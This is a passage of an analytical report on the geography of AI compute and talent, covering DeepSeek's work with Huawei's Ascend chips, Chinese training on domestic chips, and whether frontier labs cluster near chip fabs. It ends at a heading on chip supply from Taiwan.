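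A lab that regularly sends checkpoints home can lose the cluster and still keep nearly all the progress of a training run. Suppose a checkpoint of a 2-trillion-parameter model needs 12 bytes per parameter, including the numbers that the training software keeps alongside each one. The file is 24 terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send it in about 32 minutes. To continue the run, the lab would need another cluster, and those are scarce.

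Copying a model home from a remote datacenter doesn't protect it from theft. Someone with physical access to the servers may be able to copy the model or tamper with it, so the lab has to trust the datacenter's operator and the host country's government. Encryption and guards help, but the lab can't easily check what happens in a building it doesn't control.

### Does building datacenters quickly improve research?

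A company that can build a datacenter quickly gets to use its chips sooner. xAI said it built the 100,000-GPU first phase of Colossus in 122 days in 2024, when such projects usually took much longer. If a competitor takes a year longer, the faster company can spend that year running experiments that the competitor can't.

Besides construction time, datacenters can face delays in connecting to the grid. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Companies such as xAI and Meta have avoided some of the delay by generating electricity on site. Local opposition can also slow projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed AI datacenters in their area.

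China seems to build datacenters faster and more cheaply than the US. Linford (2026), in *China built an AI campus's first phase*, summarizes a SemiAnalysis visit to a campus in Inner Mongolia, where the energy company Envision finished a 120-megawatt first phase within a year at about a fifth of the American cost. This helps only if there are enough good chips for the datacenters, and Chinese companies are short of them, including at Huawei's Horinger site in the same region.

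A lab doesn't need to build datacenters quickly if it can rent them from a company that does. Anthropic and OpenAI became leading labs mostly on other companies' datacenters, and xAI's fast construction did not put its models ahead of theirs. Any lab that can pay for early access, including one in another country, can benefit from fast construction. Renting works less well when compute is so scarce that owners keep it for themselves, which gives an edge to companies with their own datacenters, such as Google and Meta.

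Skill in running a cluster looks like a clearer source of research advantage. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a conventional run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving it training only 44% of the time. They changed the software so that a GPU failure restarted only the copy of the model using that GPU. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%, which is like adding about 80,000 GPUs to a conventional cluster, almost certainly at a much lower cost.

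## What does China's use of domestic AI chips show?

Chinese AI labs already have the arrangement that the Semiconductor Industry Association wants for American ones, with chip design, fabs and AI research in the same country. But China's fabs are weaker than TSMC's, and American export controls restrict its labs' access to the best foreign chips. That makes China the best available test of whether proximity helps AI research, though an imperfect one, because the labs that turned to a nearby supplier also had to accept worse chips.

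"Nearby" mostly means in the same country here. DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou are about 1,000 kilometers from Huawei's in Shenzhen.

### DeepSeek and Huawei, from R2 to V5

Running finished models on Huawei's chips went well early on. Over the Lunar New Year holiday in January 2025, Huawei and DeepSeek set up and checked more than 3,000 Ascend chips to run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's cloud, according to a book cited in Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026).

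Training was much harder. In August 2025 three anonymous sources said that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to work on site, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia for training while still using Ascend for inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025). Some analysts blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and poor software.

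If the story is true, on-site help from the chip designer's engineers wasn't enough to make up for those problems. Haste may also have contributed to the failure. Chinese authorities reportedly pushed DeepSeek toward Huawei's chips after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, and DeepSeek had hoped to launch R2 in May.

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found no evidence that it had used them for pre-training. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the lab had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculated that these would be enough to serve DeepSeek's users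 and do much of the post-training.

In June 2026 a team that included Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions post-trained V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest V4 model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek wasn't among the partners Feng listed, so the project is little evidence of how well DeepSeek and Huawei work together.

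This run is better documented than the R2 failure. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the team's technical paper, describes the bottlenecks the team met on Huawei's 384-chip system and an AI agent that tuned low-level code for the chips. But the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained.

The strongest evidence that DeepSeek and Huawei cooperate is public software. On September 30, DeepSeek released versions of its earlier Nvidia tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. They include TileLang, a language for writing the small programs that do a chip's heavy arithmetic, and DeepEP, which moves data between a model's experts. According to Eastmoney's article, Huawei opened its low-level instructions to support the work, and the two companies jointly defined a way of networking the chips.

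In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for customers on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short partly because the system had already processed most of the input and stored the results.

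DeepSeek has reportedly influenced the design of future Huawei chips, but this has not been confirmed. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes the two companies as having a closer relationship than a supplier and customer usually do. Nobody has published a list of features that Huawei changed at DeepSeek's request.

The plan to pre-train DeepSeek's next model, V5, on Ascend is also unconfirmed. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the Ascend 950 as the core training hardware. Eastmoney's article and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) both rely on one Chinese news group, Cailian Press, which cited unnamed industry sources, so they count as a single report.

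DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster that could do the job. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says it will have at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, ten times the number Liang reportedly mentioned to investors.

### Which models have Chinese labs pre-trained on domestic chips?

Pre-training demands more of the hardware than post-training because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results for weeks. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware.

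A few developers say they have managed without it:

| Model | Developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5 (January 2024) | iFlytek, a speech and language company | Reportedly the first language model trained entirely on domestic hardware |
| Spark X1 (2025) | iFlytek | Reportedly the first such reasoning model |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | Huawei | Huawei's own account of a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips |
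| GLM-Image (January 2026) | Z.ai, a Beijing lab | Z.ai's announcement, though part of this image generator began as an older language model |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan, a food-delivery company | Meituan's account of a run on more than 50,000 domestic chips |

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the most important case, because its training run was several times larger than any that Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet to complete full training on Chinese-made chips. Meituan didn't disclose how long the run took or how often it failed, so Cunningham checked whether the claim was plausible.

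Only about 48 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used about 35 trillion tokens. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which points to Huawei's older 910B or something similar. The 910B can do 376 trillion operations a second. Cunningham assumed that a run gets 30% of that speed, as Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra, and makes progress 40% to 75% of the time. At 60%, the number of days is

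$$\frac{6\times(48\times10^{9})\times(35\times10^{12})}{50{,}000\times(376\times10^{12})\times0.30\times0.60\times86{,}400}\approx 34.$$

Across the full range for time spent training, the run would take 28 to 52 days. That is feasible, but the arithmetic can't confirm that the run happened as Meituan described.

Meituan's model is good but not at the frontier. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports the company's claim that the model matched or beat leading American models on some coding tests. According to Cunningham, independent tests put it closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

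Chips described as domestic may also contain parts made abroad. Huawei used shell companies to order logic dies for the 910B from TSMC, which made more than 2 million of them, by an estimate that Blablová and Rahman cite. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the chip used in the June post-training run, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. So if Meituan did use 910Bs, it may have trained China's best example of a domestic model partly on dies made in Taiwan. These runs show that Chinese labs can use chips designed nearby, but they are much weaker evidence that the labs can rely on chips made nearby.

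### How good are the chips, and how many are there?

The Ascend 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing because Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make it. SMIC's yields at 7 nm were reportedly below 50% in mid-2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei put two dies of about 400 square millimeters in the 950, down from two of about 665 in the 910C, probably to get more working dies from each wafer.

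The yield formula from the discussion of chip design shows why. In an Epoch AI example, a 137-square-millimeter phone chip has a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, a 665-square-millimeter die would yield about 18% and a 400-square-millimeter die about 35%. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would have less computing power.

Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Some have defects, and others use too much power or run too slowly. Nvidia sorts its compute dies by quality, but Huawei also sorts its memory and puts the weaker memory with the weaker dies. This lets Huawei use parts it would otherwise throw away, but it leaves customers with many versions of the same chip. Shan and Patel don't give a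 yield figure.

Memory supply limits chip production more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Huawei therefore gave the 950PR slower memory that Chinese firms can produce in volume, and saves the faster memory for the 950DT, the version of the 950 that DeepSeek reportedly wants.

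Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, or roughly 25 times as much (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

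The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures don't support that. Nvidia's output could approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Huawei could reach half of that by growing 57-fold. Growth on that scale is still very unlikely, so the council is probably right that Huawei will stay far behind, even if its hundredfold figure is wrong. The council wants to keep the export controls, which gives it a reason to stress how much they hurt China.

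Satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia give evidence of the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in these images to estimate how much power the buildings can use, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

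The method gives a wide 90% range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China could build a bigger cluster by putting more of its chips in one place, since Horinger held only about 11% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026. But all 907,000 of those chips together would equal about 690,000 H100s, roughly 60% of Colossus 2.

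DeepSeek's planned cluster faces the same limit. Each 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 of them would be about as powerful as Horinger is now. They would also take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch AI thinks 80,000 of those 320,000 will rely on smuggled memory.

### Is nearness paying off?

On an optimistic view, the R2 failure began a learning process in which Huawei and DeepSeek now improve each other's work. Shan and Patel think neither could succeed alone, because Huawei has no frontier lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. Epoch AI describes how this could become self-reinforcing. Labs expose faults by pushing the chips hard, Huawei fixes them, and the better chips let labs build better models, which expose new faults. Nvidia gained much of its software lead this way. Epoch AI thinks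 the process has barely begun in China.

The 950 partly fits this account. Unlike the 910C, it supports the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek uses for training. It also supports the programming style that Nvidia's chips use, although this took up scarce die area. But Nvidia's H100 had both features in 2022, so Huawei could have copied them without advice from DeepSeek.

Analysts disagree about Huawei's software. Shan and Patel call it mature, while Epoch AI wrote a few weeks earlier that it was years behind Nvidia's. They may have different users in mind. DeepSeek has written excellent code for its own models, but other teams still have a lot to rebuild. The developers of *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), an image-and-text model that they trained and ran entirely on Ascend, had to rewrite the code that runs its experts because the original used a language meant for Nvidia-style chips. *On the Limitations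 of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, only partly matches the Nvidia version, and the gap varies by release.

A pessimist would say that Chinese labs use Ascend because they can't get enough Nvidia chips, and pay heavily for it. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does as much training as eight to ten Ascend 950DTs, but only as much inference as about three. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs around $20,000, and puts the price of the comparable Nvidia chip at roughly $40,000. At those prices, a lab using Ascend would pay four to five times as much for the same training and about one and a half times as much for the same inference. These ratios don't include the cost of the extra buildings and networking.

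Training also takes longer on slower chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, in about 49 days. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. The final training run may use a fifth or less of all the computing that a new model needs, so slower chips delay the earlier experiments too.

DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, and other Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad. These choices suggest that working closely with Huawei does not give Chinese labs better results than buying from Nvidia.

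Both accounts can be partly true, because the export controls gave DeepSeek and Huawei a reason to cooperate, and their cooperation has made the controls less harmful to them. It has produced an inference service that works at scale, but there is no evidence yet that it has closed much of the gap in pre-training. It also isn't clear that being nearby explains what has worked. Huawei opened its chips' instructions to a customer it badly needed. Amazon did the same for Anthropic, whose offices are farther from Amazon's chip designers than DeepSeek's are from Huawei's. Being in the same country mattered mainly because American rules make it risky for anyone elsewhere to use Huawei's chips.

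### What could 2027 settle?

The most useful result would be a completed V5, pre-trained on Ascend 950 chips, with a technical paper that gives the number of chips, the length of the run and the share of the chips' theoretical speed that DeepSeek achieved. Huawei's 30% for Pangu Ultra is one baseline. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on Nvidia chips, though the models differ too much for a strict comparison. If DeepSeek reached 45% on Ascend, its cluster would do as much work as one with 50% more chips running at 30%. That would be good evidence for co-design, especially if V5 also came close to American models trained with several times more compute.

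If DeepSeek returned to Nvidia, as it did with R2, that would support the view that Ascend is a costly second best. So would DeepSeek finishing V5 on Ascend only by using far more chips and time than planned. A delay would be harder to interpret. If Huawei couldn't deliver enough 950DTs, the problem would be memory supply, which wouldn't show how well DeepSeek and Huawei work together.

Success would still leave open whether DeepSeek had to be near Huawei. DeepSeek's code is public, and TechNode reported in December that Huawei was beginning to offer Ascend 950 computing overseas. If a team in another country got similar speeds by downloading the code, it would have gained the benefit without the engineers' help. If only labs with regular access to Huawei's staff could do it, being nearby would look more valuable.

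If American export rules loosened and DeepSeek still did its largest training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, that would suggest it preferred the partnership. But Beijing has pressed labs to buy domestic chips and to justify their Nvidia orders, so political pressure could also explain that decision.

Next year's hardware will probably reveal little about DeepSeek's influence on chip design. A new AI chip has a lead time of at least 18 months, so advice that DeepSeek gave Huawei in October 2026 would not appear in a finished chip before the spring of 2028. Huawei plans to ship the Ascend 970 late in 2028.

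## Do AI researchers and frontier labs gather where hardware is made?

AI research and chipmaking are found together in the United States, which has the frontier labs and a growing number of fabs, and in China, which has a chip industry and AI labs close to the frontier. Other countries make hardware that American labs can't do without, but none of them has a frontier lab.

### Nine countries compared

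The model counts in the table below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models. Models on the list advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or were historically important. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts all of Europe at roughly 5% in 2026.

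| Country | Leading fabs or key chip tools | Strongest AI labs | Notable models in 2025 | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intel and TSMC fabs in Arizona, Micron's memory | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 50 | About 75% |
| China | SMIC, well behind TSMC | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | 30 | 15% or less |
| Taiwan | TSMC, the leading foundry | None near the frontier | None listed | Part of the other 10% |
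| South Korea | Samsung's fabs, Samsung and SK Hynix memory | LG AI Research | 5 | Part of the other 10% |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | None near the frontier | None listed | Part of the other 10% |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | None near the frontier | None listed | Part of Europe's 5% |
| United Kingdom | None | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | 1 | Part of Europe's 5% |
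| France | None | Mistral AI | 1 | Part of Europe's 5% |
| Canada | None | Cohere | 1 | Part of the other 10% |

These figures are rough. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% measured by computing power and 11.5% measured by electricity use. The second figure is higher because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Stanford HAI's chart of models covers only selected countries, so it may leave out a model or two from Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands.

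### Hardware without a frontier lab

Taiwan is the clearest evidence that making the hardware isn't enough to bring frontier AI research there. In March 2025 Foxconn, a big Taiwanese company that builds servers for customers worldwide, announced its first large language model, FoxBrain. Foxconn started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained the model in about four weeks on 120 Nvidia H100 chips, or 15 servers at eight chips each.

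Taiwan gets little compute from making AI chips because a foundry doesn't own what it makes. The chips belong to Nvidia or Google, and Nvidia sells them to whoever will pay. A lab in Hsinchu has to outbid Microsoft for them, just as a lab in Toronto does.

The Netherlands is similar. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI lab Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder.

The idea that nearby hardware manufacturing helps AI research fits South Korea better than Taiwan. South Korean organizations released five notable models in 2025, more than the United Kingdom, France and Canada combined, and LG AI Research developed four of them. The Economist counted 244 South Korean lead authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference, compared with 230 British ones. Stanford HAI found that 20% of South Korea's AI specialists work on hardware and connected devices, the highest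 share of any country it covered.

Something other than memory chips probably explains why universities in South Korea and Singapore rose in a ranking of elite AI institutions. South Korean companies have been among the leaders in memory since the 1990s, but KAIST, the country's top AI university, rose twelve places only after 2022. Singapore's two largest universities also climbed, and Singapore has no leading-edge logic fab.

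A successful chip industry could even hold back AI research by hiring people who might otherwise have done it. Taiwanese chip companies are short of staff, and Yu (2026), in *TSIA 30*, treats the shortage as a threat to the industry's resilience. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, others hold recruitment campaign in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that fourteen Taiwanese companies and a government agency went to California in September offering more than 1,000 jobs in Taiwan. An AI start-up in Hsinchu would compete with them for engineers. Grossman and Helpman's model predicts this kind of trade-off because workers who make goods can't also do research. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI.

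### Strong research without a leading fab

Canada, the United Kingdom and France have produced important AI research without having leading-edge chip factories. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI. They trained it on two off-the-shelf Nvidia gaming chips.

Google bought the three researchers' start-up a few months later, and bought DeepMind, in London, in 2014. Both labs did outstanding work without a nearby fab, but they joined a rich American company before AI training became very expensive. Mistral and Cohere have stayed independent, and their models are further from the frontier. The European and Canadian cases are better evidence that people can make discoveries far from fabs than that a country without fabs can keep a frontier lab of its own.

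Comparing places within the United States is useful because American labs share the same laws, language and investors. Oregon, Phoenix and Idaho, where Micron is based, are centers of chipmaking, but none has a frontier lab. OpenAI, Anthropic and most of Google's AI work outside London are in the Bay Area. Intel closed its last large fab in Silicon Valley in about 2009, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

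Defenders of the industrial commons can reasonably argue that fabs made Silicon Valley what it is. Eugene Kleiner, who helped found the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, co-founded the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 1972. Don Valentine, a former Fairchild sales manager, founded Sequoia Capital the same year. Some of the money behind today's AI labs comes from firms like these. But the benefit took decades to arrive and outlasted the fabs, so it doesn't suggest that Phoenix will have a frontier lab soon or that San Francisco is about to lose its own.

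### Other explanations for the pattern

Nine countries are too few to show much. Six of them make chips or key tools, and both countries with labs at or near the frontier are among those six. But two countries picked at random from the nine would both be hardware makers 42% of the time (15 of 36 possible pairs), so the overlap is not evidence of a link.

Money could also explain where frontier labs gather. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But Chinese labs have stayed fairly close to the frontier even though China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Revenue therefore can't be the whole explanation.

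The United States and China also have the two largest economies and much of the best university research. Tsinghua and Stanford have each produced 26 notable models over the past decade or so, and Carnegie Mellon has produced 25. A Taiwanese or Dutch lab would have a home market of about 20 million people. Sharing a language with Britain and Canada may help too, since American companies can easily sell there, and it makes it easier for British and Canadian researchers to leave.

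Google DeepMind is one of the world's best AI labs, and much of it is in London. If labs are classified by where their researchers work, the United Kingdom has a frontier lab but no leading fab, which is good evidence that a lab doesn't need fabs nearby. DeepMind could also be counted as an American lab with a British office, because Google funds and controls it. Location seems the better basis for judging whether distance damages research, since DeepMind's London staff are far from both the fabs and most of Google's chip designers. Ownership matters more for judging who could lose access to chips.

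### Where AI researchers trained and where they work

The think tank MacroPolo tracked the careers of leading AI researchers by looking at who had papers accepted at NeurIPS. It closed in 2025, and a branch of the Carnegie Endowment took over the project. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. It treats the country where researchers took their first degree as their country of origin.

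In the 2025 sample, China produced 57% of these researchers and employed 41%, while the United States produced 13% and employed 34%. In 2022, the United States had employed 46% and China 27%. The United States still gains researchers through migration. It employed about 2,100 more than it produced in the 2025 sample, while China employed about 1,700 fewer. For every American-trained researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-trained researchers worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

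The main change is that more Chinese researchers stay in China. Of those who had studied there, 57% worked there in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The equivalent figure was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

Conference papers are a poor guide to who works at frontier labs. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at labs that keep their methods secret. A lab could therefore have many strong researchers who don't appear in conference papers. The Economist also looked at 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5, some of them in marketing or design, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

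Other data suggest that America's pull has weakened. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, though more still arrive than leave. University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* found that most American allies have a net loss of AI researchers, except South Korea and Saudi Arabia. But Stanford HAI's 2025 figures show South Korea losing slightly more than it gained, so it isn't clear that even a strong hardware industry helps a country keep its AI researchers.

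### Who built DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek now works closely with Huawei, so it is a good place to look for a link between hardware and talent. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the lab's first five papers. Only 24% had ever had ties to an American institution, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States.

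In a June 2026 Hoover Institution update covering seven papers and 356 authors, Johnston and Zegart could establish affiliations for 271 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Eighty authors had worked or studied in the United States. They were the most cited group, and most are now in China. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of these also returned to China.

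A core team of 31 people appears on all seven papers, and ten of them have worked only in China. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. Both may be right, because a visiting post or an internship abroad gives someone a foreign affiliation without a degree. The two groups may also differ.

Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave, and that many researchers trained in China now never go to the United States. Their study doesn't cover hardware, but DeepSeek recruited the researchers who wrote its first five papers while it was training on Nvidia's chips, before it tried to train R2 on Huawei's. So a partnership with a nearby chip designer can't have drawn them.

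### Does hardware affect where AI researchers go?

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks 100 Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. Those who returned were influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI.

Sheehan and Zhuang say researchers left mostly for political and personal reasons. Chinese students faced visa delays and talk of a complete ban. Prosecutors accused several Chinese researchers of crimes in cases that later collapsed, and in a 2021 survey 42% of Chinese university researchers said they felt racially profiled by the US government. China also became a much better place to do leading AI research, so people no longer had to move abroad and work in a second language.

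The Economist spoke to young researchers who had moved back from the United States, and they mentioned the job market, interesting work and being close to family. Chinese government programs offer returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000) a year, research grants and help with housing. Neither article mentions anyone who moved to be near a fab or a chip designer.

Access to chips seems to matter. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said in 2024 that he had tried to hire a senior researcher from Meta, who told him to come back when he had 10,000 H100s. But such a researcher cares how many chips the employer has, wherever they were made. Sheehan and Zhuang also list better access to advanced chips among America's advantages, and most of those chips come from Taiwan.

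Even access to chips doesn't outweigh everything else for researchers. Chinese labs have had worse hardware than American ones since the export controls began in October 2022, yet the share of researchers who stayed in China rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. That share should have fallen if good hardware were the main attraction. Tighter American visa rules may explain part of the rise, since some who stayed may have wanted to leave. The rules could soon get stricter for people with job offers. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the visa American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

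### Chip engineers do follow fabs

Process engineers have to work at the fab, so they have much less choice than AI researchers about where they live. When Samsung's spending on its older chip site in Austin, Texas, fell by nearly 75% in 2025, the site's workforce shrank by 32% (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Austin chip workforce shrinks 32% as Taylor 2nm fab nears opening*). Meanwhile, activity was increasing at Samsung's new fab in Taylor, less than an hour's drive away.

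TSMC had to bring experienced workers to Arizona. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees there had come from Taiwan. TSMC also sent new American engineers to Taiwan, often for a year or more, to learn the work in a running fab. This was slow, but Chen reported in July 2026 that the first Arizona fab was contributing to TSMC's profits.

TSMC's Arizona workforce has grown since then, but it is still small. *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west* (Lee, 2026) cites local estimates that 100,000 people move to the state every year. TSMC's entire staff there equals about 3.5% of that number. Managers are scarce as well as technicians. *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii* (Chen, 2026) reports that Mii, one of the company's two chief operating officers, said in September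 2026 that it faced a gap in management talent as it expanded abroad.

The United States may not have enough people for all the fabs that companies have announced. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics forecast that the American chip industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them could go unfilled. That forecast may be too high, because the association was asking for government money at the time and forecasts of shortages usually assume that wages won't rise much to attract workers. But TSMC has since announced many more fabs, which could make the shortage larger. Liesl Folks, who directs a semiconductor center at the University of Arizona, told the National Academies that building fabs in the United States would intensify the competition for people with technical degrees. She also said it is "plausible" that closer contact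 between designers and manufacturers would speed up innovation in AI chips (Lowry 2024, *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy*).

Chinese companies have tried to gain manufacturing skills by hiring people who have them. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, worked for Samsung and then became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. He said in 2020 that his team had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm technology in about three years. Taiwan responded to such hiring in 2021 by telling recruitment companies to remove advertisements for jobs in mainland China. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of recruiting engineers in Taiwan through a front company registered in Samoa.

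In 2023, South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung and SK Hynix executive with stealing plans for a Samsung fab in order to build a copy in China. They said he had hired about 200 people from the two companies. The copy was never finished because an investor pulled out.

These cases support Pisano and Shih's claim that know-how moves when people change jobs, and show that it can cross a border even when the factory doesn't move. Hiring Liang and other experienced engineers probably saved SMIC years of trial and error, but SMIC still trails TSMC, partly because export controls keep it from buying ASML's most advanced machines.

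### Where do AI labs find hardware engineers?

Frontier labs now employ hardware engineers, but far fewer than chip companies do. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had a chip team of about 20 people, led by engineers who had worked on Google's TPUs. Anthropic's chip team is similarly small. Both labs could recruit from the many experienced chip designers at Google, Nvidia, Apple and other Bay Area companies. A new lab in a city without chip designers would find it harder to build such a team.

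That advantage comes from being near chip designers rather than fabs. Silicon Valley had both when the industry began, and the designers stayed when the fabs left. If the designers had left with the fabs, OpenAI would have had to look elsewhere for its team.

Some American companies that design AI hardware have also put engineers near the factories. In November 2025, Google opened a center in Taipei for engineers who work on its AI servers. It is Google's largest such center outside the United States. Nvidia is planning a large office in the same city.

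Giroud and colleagues offer a reason to expect that an American company could learn from Taiwan's chip industry by opening an office there. In their data, a company benefited from a distant tech cluster only if it employed inventors there, and having just a factory in the cluster brought no benefit. They suggest that the inventors pick up local knowledge and pass it on to colleagues elsewhere. A site whose company had inventors in larger clusters (at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th) produced about 8% more patents per inventor. All of these sites were in the United States, so the benefit could be smaller between California and Taiwan. But an office for a few hundred engineers in Taipei or Hsinchu costs far less than a fab in Arizona, and it may be the cheaper way to learn what TSMC's neighbors know.

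## What happens to a frontier lab if distant chip production stops?

If a blockade cut off chips from Taiwan, a frontier lab could run out of hardware even if it understood that hardware perfectly. An engineering office in Taipei can help an American company learn from TSMC's neighbors, but it can't get chips out. The harm to the lab would depend on how much it buys from Taiwan and how long it could manage on the chips it already has.

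### How much of the supply comes from Taiwan?

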